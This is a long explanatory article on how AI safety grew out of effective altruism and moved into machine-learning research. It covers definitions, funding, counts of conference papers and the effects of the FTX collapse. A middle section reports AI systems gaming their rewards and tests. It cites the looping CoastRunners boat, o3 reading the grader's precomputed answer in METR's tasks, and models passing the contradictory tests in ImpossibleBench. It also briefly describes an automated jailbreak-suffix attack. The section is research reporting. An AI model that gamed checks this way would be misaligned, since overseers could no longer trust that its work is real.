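# How AI safety grew out of effective altruism and into machine learning since 2022

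## AI safety and effective altruism before 2022

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time. For about a decade the two shared many people, funders and ideas. In early 2022 most of the few hundred people working full-time on the risks of advanced AI owed their funding, training or job to organisations with ties to EA. Since then much of the work has moved into AI companies, universities, government institutes and conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. The connection between AI safety and EA has also become a political issue. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, called EA one of the most contested ideas in Washington and Silicon Valley in an October 2026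 explainer.

### The terms

Effective altruism began as a way of thinking about charity. The Standard traces it to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone willing to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives far away, since distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) dates the name to a December 2011 vote among seventeen people who were founding the Centre for Effective Altruism.

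MacAskill defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and then acting on the answer. "Good" means, as a first approximation, wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The definition includes no duty to sacrifice anything, and 80 per cent of the movement's leaders who answered a 2015 survey opposed adding one. As a result, effective altruism has no clear membership. A person can choose a job because of the movement's arguments without ever using its name, and anyone counting effective altruists among AI researchers has to decide whether to include such people.

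Another idea that connects the movement to AI is existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. He did not count a conventional world war, however horrible, because humanity could recover.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. MacAskill proposed the word in 2017, though the view is older. The longtermist case for working on AI is roughly that future people matter as much as people alive now, and there may be vastly more of them if humanity survives. If, for illustration, 800 billion people are still to come, a hundred times today's population, then lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million would be worth 800,000 future lives in expectation. If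 advanced AI is a plausible cause of extinction and hardly anyone works on the problem, an extra researcher working on it does unusual good.

Every step of that argument can be disputed. But someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within their lifetime doesn't need the part about future generations, so they can reject both longtermism and effective altruism and still want to work on AI safety.

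Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. This is difficult because people are bad at writing down what they want. Developers often train a system to maximise a reward, a number that stands for success, and the system may raise that number in ways nobody intended. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean et al., 2021) describes the motivation as aligning systems with intended rather than specified rewards. AI safety also covers problems beyond alignment, such as a perfectly obedient system being used by someone who wants to build a weapon.

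### How the two became joined

Worry about AI is older than effective altruism. In July 2000, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the wiki *Timeline of AI safety*, its stated purpose until 2006 was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the design features he thought would make such an AI benevolent.

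The institute later turned from building such a system to reducing the risk that an "intelligence explosion" would end in catastrophe. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from this idea, which I. J. Good proposed in 1965: machines clever enough to improve themselves would keep finding further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. The institute's early milieu was transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. The investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were key funders of the young field. In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

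Yudkowsky also gathered an audience through his posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson started in 2006. LessWrong grew out of those posts and became the main forum of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason better by attending to evidence and probabilities. Some of these people thought like effective altruists before the movement had a name. In January 2003, a contributor to a wiki for singularity enthusiasts wrote an entry on "effective altruism", arguing that work on the singularity did more lasting good than a gift to an AIDS charity. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the ties between AI safety and the new movement strengthened in 2013.

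Bostrom brought the same concern to Oxford University, where his Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005. Ord later worked at the institute. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of machines far more capable than humans, reached readers who had never heard of LessWrong, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking spoke publicly about the danger that same year. A footnote in MacAskill's chapter shows how close the circles had become by 2019. He lists the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, among those who had endorsed the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition, along with Ord, Karnofsky and Nate Soares of MIRI as individuals.

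Well before 2022, money with roots in effective altruism was going to organisations outside the movement. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, made AI safety a focus area in 2016. The *Timeline of AI safety* reports that in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, a young machine-learning laboratory, and $3.75 million to MIRI, which had worked on AI safety for seventeen years. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

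Effective altruism also brought people into AI safety. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation founded in Oxford in 2011, came to recommend AI safety as one of the most valuable careers for graduates. Student groups did similar work on campuses. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imagined computer-science student who joins such a group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, and takes a job at a technology company building language models while reading safety papers in the evenings. The student is a composite, so the example doesn't show how many people took this route, but it does show how student groups introduced people to the reading, forums introduced them to the arguments and to colleagues, and career advice helped them find a job in the field.

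Much early AI safety work happened outside academia. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem, avoiding academia's drawbacks but perhaps also losing some of its strengths. They had some reason to work separately, since many machine-learning researchers regarded the subject as premature at best. Andrew Ng, one of the best known, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

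### The academic strand

Unlike Ng, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, was publicly raising the problem of control by 2013. The textbook discussed Yudkowsky's work, according to an archived version of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* article. In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

Part of the academic approach was to restate alignment as a problem that AI researchers already knew how to study. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and the system searches for behaviour that earns it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches a person's behaviour and infers what reward the person is pursuing. Andrus and colleagues describe researchers who build on this idea, using game theory to treat a human and an AI as collaborators, so that the AI has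 to learn the human's goal instead of being given it. The work is mathematical, and a student could write a doctorate on it without taking a position on the far future.

The other landmark of 2016 was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, credit the paper with setting the field's early technical agenda. *Concrete Problems* framed the subject as harmful behaviour arising from "poor design of real-world AI systems", which covers both a badly trained cleaning robot and a superintelligence. A researcher with no interest in extinction risk could work on such problems and publish the results.

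MacAskill claims that in 2016 effective altruism gave "significant impetus and support" to technical AI safety as a mainstream area of machine learning. As a founder of the movement, he has a stake in the claim, and he gives no figures for AI, though the same sentence has them for bed nets and caged hens. The claim is still plausible because the academic and EA circles overlapped. Amodei had once been Karnofsky's roommate. In 2021 he co-founded the AI company Anthropic with his sister Daniela, who is now Karnofsky's wife, and several other former OpenAI staff, while Christiano set up the Alignment Research Center. Such support would not mean that effective altruism created the field, since Russell had a long career in AI before the movement existed.

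A much larger body of university work had even less to do with the movement. Researchers working on robustness try to keep a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or someone has tampered with them, while those working on interpretability, or explainability, try to show how a system arrives at its outputs. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 on eleven topics, including robustness, interpretability, fairness, privacy and value alignment. They found a marked increase from 2015, with interpretability contributing the most growth. Value alignment was growing quickly but remained small, and there was little work on reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Near-term uses in medicine, transport and robotics drove most of the growth.

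Juric and colleagues tuned their searches until about nine in ten sampled results were relevant, but they did not read all the papers, so their count includes some irrelevant ones. Decision trees and fuzzy systems, which have little connection to fears about superintelligence, are among the most frequent keywords. Juric and colleagues also warn that much interesting work appeared only as preprints, blog posts or comments, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research. Rationalists and effective altruists did much of their thinking on blogs, so a count of papers understates their share of the work.

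### Three senses of the field

Whether effective altruists built most of AI safety or a small part of it therefore depends on how "AI safety" is defined, and people who measure the field's size use at least three definitions.

The narrow sense covers work aimed at catastrophic risk, meaning human extinction, loss of control over AI, or very large disasters. Andrus and colleagues use a similar definition, associating AI safety with extinction and treating it as a separate subfield from fair machine learning, which deals with inequity, and from research on accidents involving robots and vehicles that operate around people. The problem with the narrow sense is that it depends on motive. Two researchers can run the same interpretability experiment, one to catch a deceptive superintelligence and the other to debug a medical scanner.

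A middle sense covers organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, whether or not they have ties to effective altruism. It is the easiest to apply because people can be counted from staff lists. It leaves out a professor who studies alignment in an ordinary computer-science department, and it requires deciding whether to count all of a company like Anthropic or only its safety teams.

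The wide sense of AI safety includes fairness, robustness and explainability as well as alignment. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of CSET, counts papers using a wide definition of safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. CSET staff labelled sample articles by that definition, and ETO then trained a classifier to label English-language AI papers the same way. ETO describes the resulting counts as estimates.

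A wide definition of AI safety can exclude work that the narrow one includes. ETO's rules ordinarily exclude research agendas and count against papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later work. Read strictly, these rules would exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and much of what Bostrom and MIRI wrote. Wide definitions also differ from one another. Juric and colleagues included privacy and AI policy, while ETO leaves out most privacy research and is doubtful about policy.

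Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field should define AI safety widely, to include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They think many safety researchers would accept that definition if asked, but in practice often treat bias or misinformation as someone else's subject. They care about the boundary because it affects who works with whom and whom governments consult as experts. That is a good argument for using the wide definition when deciding whom to invite to a hearing, but the definition is less helpful for measuring effective altruism's place in the field. It includes thousands of papers on subjects the movement had little to do with, so most AI safety work in this sense was never part of effective altruism and could hardly have left it.

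In early 2022, AI safety in the narrow sense was still a small field that depended heavily on effective altruism for money and recruits, while a far larger academic literature on robustness, interpretability and fairness grew alongside it. AI safety had workshops at the big machine-learning conferences but, as Andrus and colleagues had noted a year earlier, no conference of its own. More effective altruist money was coming from the new Future Fund of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange.

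## How safety questions became machine-learning research

Safety questions entered machine learning mainly because researchers became able to test them. A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to continue or answer whatever a person writes. A researcher can give one a goal in plain English, question it about the goal and record what it does. Earlier AI systems mostly played one game or sorted one kind of image, which left few ways to study deception or disobedience. Language models also became commercial products, so their faults mattered to people unfamiliar with Nick Bostrom's writing on AI risk.

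### From thought experiment to measured fault

The worry about mis-specified goals shows how this happened. In 2003 Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose overriding goal was to make paperclips. It converts the Earth, and then a growing part of space, into paperclip factories, because its goal leaves out everything else that people value. A machine-learning researcher could find this convincing or silly but had no experiment to run. The few people who worked on the problem full-time mostly used philosophy, logic and decision theory, and their results rarely appeared at machine-learning conferences.

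By 2016 researchers could show in a video game how a system might score well without doing what they intended. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described a system that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The experimenters had assumed a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the system found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove the boat in circles there, hitting other boats and catching fire. On average, it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

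A year later Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind made this kind of reward hacking easier to measure. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of two-dimensional worlds, each a few squares across. In the worlds about mis-specified goals, the system trained on a reward it could observe, while the experimenters kept a hidden score for what they wanted. The gap between the two numbers measured the fault. An ordinary researcher could now download a world, reproduce the problem on one computer, try a fix and report whether the gap had closed, which is how many machine-learning papers work. The results were also easy to dismiss, because a boat going round in circles might only mean that someone should have written a better reward.

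That reply is weaker for language models, because nobody knows how to write down a reward for a good answer to any possible question. Developers instead ask people to compare pairs of answers. They use the comparisons to train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the language model to get high scores from it. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains the language model on only an estimate of what people want.

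Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a model optimises that estimate too hard, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements are expensive, so they used one large reward model as a stand-in for the human judge. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. In the simplest version, the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. As *n* grows, the chosen answers drift away from what the language model would normally write. Gao and colleagues measured the drift as *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The stand-in judge's score, *R*, roughly followed

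R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data. *R* rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls, even though the small reward model's score goes on rising. Past the peak, more optimisation gives better marks and worse answers. A doctoral student with a few graphics processors and an openly available model could repeat the experiment, try a better reward model and show how far the peak moved.

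In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reported that OpenAI's o3, one of the most capable commercial models, had gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) at a set of AI research tasks. In one attempt, o3 was asked to make a program run faster. It instead traced back through the evaluation software, found the correct answer that the grader had already calculated, and returned it. On METR's broader set of software tasks, o3 gamed the scoring in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR suggested that the difference might arise because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks, so the 30 per cent rate depends a good deal on how the tester sets up the test.

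Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini avoided part of this problem with *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions has to fail, so any model that passes has gamed the test. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version. In February 2026 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warned in the *International AI Safety Report* that it had become more common for models to find loopholes in evaluations. By this stage researchers didn't need to train anything. They could pay for access to several companies' models, run the same tests on each and compare how often the models gamed them. The companies also wanted to know, because customers don't pay for code that only looks finished.

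Machine-learning researchers took up the part of Bostrom's argument that they could test with benchmarks, and these experiments support only that part. The experiments show that people state goals badly and that capable systems exploit the difference between the stated goal and the intended one. A pass rate on programming tasks is little evidence of whether such a system would also seize resources or resist a shutdown.

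Some safety research began without language models or a theory of superintelligence. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map that groups papers by their citations. They found eight clusters with a large share of work on robustness, interpretability or reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014 and grew rapidly from around 2017, after researchers had found that imperceptible changes to a photo could lead an image classifier to label a school bus an ostrich. The European Union came a close second to the United States in interpretability research. Toner and Acharya suggest that a 2016 privacy law may have spurred European researchers, because some lawyers read it as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

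*A genealogy of AI safety*, a table of 323 documented events between 2005 and June 2026, also describes as "too tidy" the story that philosophers raised the alarm and language models then convinced researchers. Some research directions merged into the mainstream while others faded, and money and attention often arrived years apart. Language models explain the growth of alignment research after 2022 much better than the robustness work that came before it.

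### Safety in machine learning's own terms

Some researchers tried to make safety recognisable as ordinary machine learning. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt presented the subject as a list of open technical problems. ML Safety, a website for researchers who want to reduce risks from advanced AI, groups such problems under four headings. Robustness means withstanding deliberate attacks and rare events. Monitoring means detecting hazards, such as unusual inputs or "trojans", hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model. Alignment covers honesty, value learning, machine ethics and "power aversion". Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce dangers in an AI system's surroundings by improving cyberdefence, informing decisions and helping AI systems cooperate.

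Many of the topics under robustness and monitoring already had researchers and datasets. Someone who worked on detecting unusual inputs could read the list and find that they were already working on safety. Power aversion is closer to the paperclip story because it concerns systems that gather more power than their task needs, but listing it with honesty and value learning makes it look like another property to measure.

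Hendrycks also worked mostly with image and text models, partly to reach a larger audience. Reinforcement learning, the method used in the boat race and the gridworlds, is a relatively small area of machine learning.

People who tracked the older field weren't sure this work belonged to it. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* was a catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. One of its compilers called Hendrycks's papers "very borderline" and thought, on reflection, that they should stay out, because such papers would probably exist even if nobody did research out of concern about transformative AI. The compiler had no complaint about their quality.

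That is a sensible test of what the concern has added to the world, but a poor guide to whether the agenda succeeded, because an agenda that draws in researchers with other motives will fail the test more and more often. The compilers' search method was biased in a similar way. They found papers mainly by asking safety organisations what they had produced and by following references in review articles, so they could easily miss work by a university group that those organisations had never heard of.

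In December 2022 the ML Safety Workshop brought the agenda to NeurIPS, one of the three main machine-learning conferences, along with ICML and ICLR. The organisers had advertised the FTX Future Fund as its sponsor, but FTX went bankrupt a few weeks before the workshop met. Effective altruist money was supposed to pay for an event whose four headings did not mention effective altruism, longtermism or extinction. The vocabulary of safety research changed well before its sources of funding changed to a comparable degree.

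### Safety papers at the main conferences

Workshops are side events, and their papers carry less prestige than those in the main programme, for which the three conferences accept only 20 to 30 per cent of submissions. Researchers with a grant from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, classified all 55,794 main-programme papers accepted from 2019 onwards and counted 2,328 as AI safety.

| Conference year | Safety papers | Safety share | All papers accepted |
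|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The 2026 row is incomplete because NeurIPS doesn't meet until December. Its 999 papers from two conferences already exceed the 744 from all three in 2025. The percentages are easier to compare, since the three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers.

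The conferences grew enormously, but that explains little of the rise. Had safety kept its 2022 share of papers, the 2025 conferences would have accepted about 118 safety papers instead of 744. Safety's share has grown roughly 25-fold since 2019, but that figure is based on only nine safety papers in 2019. If the classifier missed just five that year, the increase would be 16-fold. The comparison with 2022 is more reliable, and it shows that the share has grown almost ninefold.

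The biggest proportional jump since 2020 came between 2023 and 2024, and the timing fits the language-model explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Papers for the 2024 conferences were due between September 2023 and May 2024, so these were the first conferences for which every author had most of a year to react. The timing alone doesn't show that language models caused the jump, because public warnings about extinction, new funding and new jobs also arrived in 2023.

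A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract and put it in one of four classes: AI safety (misalignment and risks from frontier models); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point rubric. The researchers revised their instructions to the model several times and published them with the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can dispute a particular label. But they give no error rate from a comparison with human readers, and they concede that the boundaries between safety and the neighbouring classes are fuzzy.

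The fuzziness matters because it affects the largest subfield, interpretability. The model classified 657 interpretability papers as safety research but put other papers about explaining AI systems in a different class. The next largest subfields are alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Studies of scheming and deception, and tests for dangerous capabilities, grew from almost no papers.

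Some of the subjects closest to the old worries barely appear in the count. It includes nine papers on control, which means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it were working against its developers. Only five are about "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it. The count leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, so it measures how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning but is a poor estimate of how much safety research exists.

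### Why other counts reach the tens of thousands

*The state of global AI safety research*, ETO's first count of AI safety articles, estimated that about 30,000 appeared between 2017 and 2022. That is about 260 times the 114 safety papers in the conference count for 2019 to 2022. ETO also estimated that the annual number of safety articles grew by 315 per cent between 2017 and 2022, and that they made up only 2 per cent of AI research.

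Most of that gap exists because the teams searched different sources. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counts about 1.2 million AI articles published between 2017 and 2022 in journals, conferences, preprint servers and similar places. The three main conferences accepted 16,042 papers from 2019 to 2022. ETO therefore started with about 75 times as many articles, partly because its period was two years longer.

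The rest of the gap, a factor of about 3.5, comes from the share each team labelled as safety, which was 0.7 per cent of the conference papers and, on these rounded totals, 2.5 per cent of ETO's articles (ETO gives 2 per cent). Much of this difference comes from definitions. Under the rules in ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, safety includes fairness and explainability, but also research on training users, on human–computer interaction, and on testing systems where people will use them, so a paper on teaching nurses when to distrust a diagnostic system could qualify.

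By 2024 the order had reversed. Safety, narrowly defined, made up 4.2 per cent of papers at the main conferences, where researchers publish new methods. That is a larger share than ETO has found across all AI research, even on its wide definition. Much of AI research consists of applications, and ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on medical uses alone from 2019 to 2024, roughly a tenth of the total.

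ETO has updated its count of AI safety articles twice. *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, with an especially big jump in 2023, but they still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research. For 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000.

Growth rates are more reliable within one edition than across several, so 30,000, 45,000 and 56,000 don't form a reliable growth curve. In the 2018 to 2023 edition, Americans contributed to 30 per cent of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The next edition replaces 2018 with 2024. American output grew by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024, so the number should have risen, but it fell to 11,829. ETO had improved its data on where authors work, which may account for the drop.

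ETO has published much more about its classifier's errors than the conference team has. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the hand-labelled sample contained 2,806 articles. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the first label 75 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if both labels were chosen by coin toss. Even trained readers with a written definition often disagreed.

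The classifier that ETO built from these labels had a precision of 73.1 per cent, meaning that about a quarter of the articles it flagged were not about safety, according to the staff. Its recall was 79.8 per cent, so it missed about a fifth of the safety articles. These errors partly cancel in a total count. If these rates held for all the articles, a count of 30,000 would be corrected to 30,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798, or about 27,500. This correction is rough because the test articles came partly from safety-related conferences and workshops. Safety is much rarer among AI papers in general, so a larger share of the articles flagged there could be false alarms.

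The way ETO trained its classifier may also have inflated the growth rate. ETO wrote 83 rules of thumb for guessing whether a paper was about safety. Most used keywords, but some used the year of publication. If the rules treat recent papers as more likely to be about safety, the classifier will tend to find growth even if the subject hasn't grown. ETO doesn't say how much difference the year-based rules made. They can't explain the whole rise, which is large and also appears in other data, but they are a reason to treat 315 per cent as approximate.

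### New researchers or new labels

The number of safety papers can grow because newcomers write them, because established researchers turn to a new problem, or because established researchers relabel their usual work as safety research. A count of papers can't separate relabelling from the other two causes.

Cases that look like relabelling are easy to find. ICLR's *Downloads 2026* (2026) lists a workshop called "Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems", which describes an older subject in newer vocabulary. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that people had also begun to use "AI safety" for problems such as bias, which annoyed some in the field while others approved.

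But research that uses a familiar method under a new name can still be new. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues published an automatic way of finding strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, lead a language model to comply. Kolter had spent years studying adversarial examples in image classifiers, and the attack uses the same kind of mathematics to find its strings. It also worked on commercial chatbots trained to refuse such requests. Nobody could have found this fault in 2017, because those chatbots did not exist.

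The best statistical reason to suspect relabelling is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which counts papers on "responsible AI" by keyword at the three main conferences and three others. The category covers privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety. The count rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, but these papers made up only about 8 per cent of papers at each of the main conferences in 2025, a share that Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019. Over the same years, safety in the narrow sense went from 0.3 to 6.1 per cent. A steady share of researchers may therefore have started describing the same kind of work as safety.

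The two counts are too inconsistent to prove it. For 2025, the conference study counts 744 safety papers at three conferences, while Stanford HAI counts only 641 on security and safety at six. Stanford HAI's keyword search must be missing some of those papers or filing them under another heading, such as transparency. If it also misses terms that came in with language models, it could fail to show a real increase. Stanford HAI's own count for security and safety rose from 276 in 2023 to 521 in 2024, the same year as the jump in the conference study.

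Another rough check is to assume that every paper on interpretability, adversarial robustness and alignment training would have appeared anyway under a different name. These make up 1,412 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 61 per cent. The assumption is too strong for interpretability but more plausible for alignment training, since a company that wants its chatbot to follow instructions would pay for much of that research whatever it thought about catastrophe. The other 916 papers cover subjects such as red-teaming, safeguards and the supervision of systems that outperform their supervisors. Some of these also resemble older research, so 916 is not a firm minimum for new work. But in 2019 the three conferences accepted only nine safety papers in total. Relabelling could plausibly explain a large part of the rise, but probably not most of those 916 papers.

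The conference team also searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers whose text they could retrieve named at least one. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51, while 120 papers thank Open Philanthropy. Safety papers with no visible link to anything on the list rose from four of nine in 2019 to 804 of 954 in 2026.

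The researchers estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which would barely change this picture. A bigger difficulty is that a link does not reliably show a connection to effective altruism. The list includes Google DeepMind and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, neither of which is an effective altruist organisation. A student who came to the subject through an effective altruism group and then published from an ordinary computer-science department would have no visible link. The figures show that most of the growth came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety, but they would look much the same whether those outsiders had changed their research or only their abstracts. Telling the two apart would require looking up what the people who wrote the 2025 safety papers were publishing in 2021. Co-authorship studies, which map who has written papers with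 whom, do at least follow individual researchers.

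## Why organisations moved away from the effective altruism name

Since late 2022, people have linked effective altruism to a huge fraud and to a failed attempt to remove the head of OpenAI, and the Trump administration has attacked it as an un-American ideology. A researcher who came to AI safety through the movement may therefore have good reason not to mention it in a paper or on a website. Many AI safety organisations now play down their ties to it. Some have changed little except their wording, while others now have different staff.

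### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's most famous donor. He learned about the movement from William MacAskill while studying at MIT, and went into finance to "earn to give", which means making as much money as possible to donate it. According to Mental Floss' *What Is Effective Altruism?*, he promised to give away his entire fortune, at one point about $26 billion, and said that his wish to help people drove him to take large financial risks. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, according to The Standard.

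In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, and the exchange could not pay them. Bankman-Fried had let Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned, use billions of dollars of their deposits. FTX went bankrupt within days, and AI safety projects lost the grants it had promised them. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024.

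The scandal damaged the reputation of the movement's ideas as well as its finances, because a man who said he was maximising the good he did had gambled with other people's savings. The Centre for Effective Altruism responds that he violated values central to the movement, such as honesty and integrity. Mental Floss doesn't blame effective altruism for the fraud, but says the fraud shows the danger of fixating on a good future outcome while failing to act with integrity in the present.

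FTX's collapse considerably damaged effective altruists' confidence in their own movement. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (West, 2023) summarises a December 2022 survey of effective altruists by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement. Average satisfaction with the community had fallen by between half a point and a point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. Jamie Elsey of Rethink Priorities added that, of 951 people who gave scores for before and after the collapse, 43 per cent reported lower satisfaction afterwards and 4 per cent reported higher. More than 30 per cent of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures.

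Outsiders seemed to care much less. One organiser of student groups at American universities wrote in 2023 that the scandals had hurt the movement among top students far less than expected, citing a Rethink Priorities survey in which only 20 per cent of people who had heard of effective altruism had heard of FTX. West's summary of the Rethink Priorities results gives a different figure. Of the 233 students surveyed between November 2022 and February 2023 who had encountered effective altruism, 13 (5.6 per cent) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the term meant or where they had first heard it.

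The two figures measure different things, since a student can know about FTX without mentioning it. The 20 per cent may come from another question in the same survey, but it looks low. In early 2025, when the scandal was fading from memory, 16 per cent of all American adults still said they had heard of FTX, and people who know about effective altruism are probably more likely to have heard of it. The 5.6 per cent may leave out many students who thought worse of the movement because, as a commenter on West's post pointed out, neither question covered this.

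Few members of the public had an opinion of effective altruism to change. YouGov, a polling company, reported in 2023 that 22 per cent of Americans were familiar with it. In *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, Rethink Priorities called this exceptionally unlikely, because people often claim to recognise a phrase made of familiar words. About 8 per cent claim to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term Rethink Priorities made up. Its researchers therefore ask people to explain effective altruism in their own words, then judge whether the answer shows real knowledge. They did this again in *Pulse 2024* and in *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025), which covered about 5,600 adults.

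| Survey of US adults | Claim to have heard of EA | Pass a loose check | Pass a strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |

FTX does seem to affect how the few people who know of effective altruism view it. In the 2024 survey, nine people mentioned FTX when explaining effective altruism. All nine disliked the movement, and they made up more than half of those who knew about it and disliked it. In 2025, people who had heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, against 5.6 from those who had not. Both results come from very small groups, and they can't show how many people FTX turned against the movement, because some had probably not heard of effective altruism before the scandal.

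Safety organisations mostly deal with officials, donors, journalists and machine-learning researchers, who are much more likely than the average voter to know about both FTX and effective altruism. The surveys provide almost no information about these people. West had heard that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX and found this plausible, though he guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimated how much their colleagues cared. When a reader asked about machine-learning researchers and the San Francisco technology scene, he said he knew of no plans to survey them.

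West's informal report on donors relies on what fundraisers at a few related organisations told him. He guessed that the FTX scandal had barely affected fundraising for specific causes, apart from the loss of FTX's own money, but had done mild to moderate harm to fundraising for effective altruism itself. If he was right, safety projects had a financial reason to describe themselves as safety projects without mentioning effective altruism.

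By 2023, organisers on American campuses were forming AI safety groups separate from effective altruism, and reputation was only one of their reasons. A group with AI in its name attracts students and professors who already know about AI. It can also pay for a retreat or an office without explaining why a group devoted to altruism is spending money on itself. These advantages would have existed even if FTX had never failed, so the move to separate groups is poor evidence of how much harm the scandal did.

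### The OpenAI board

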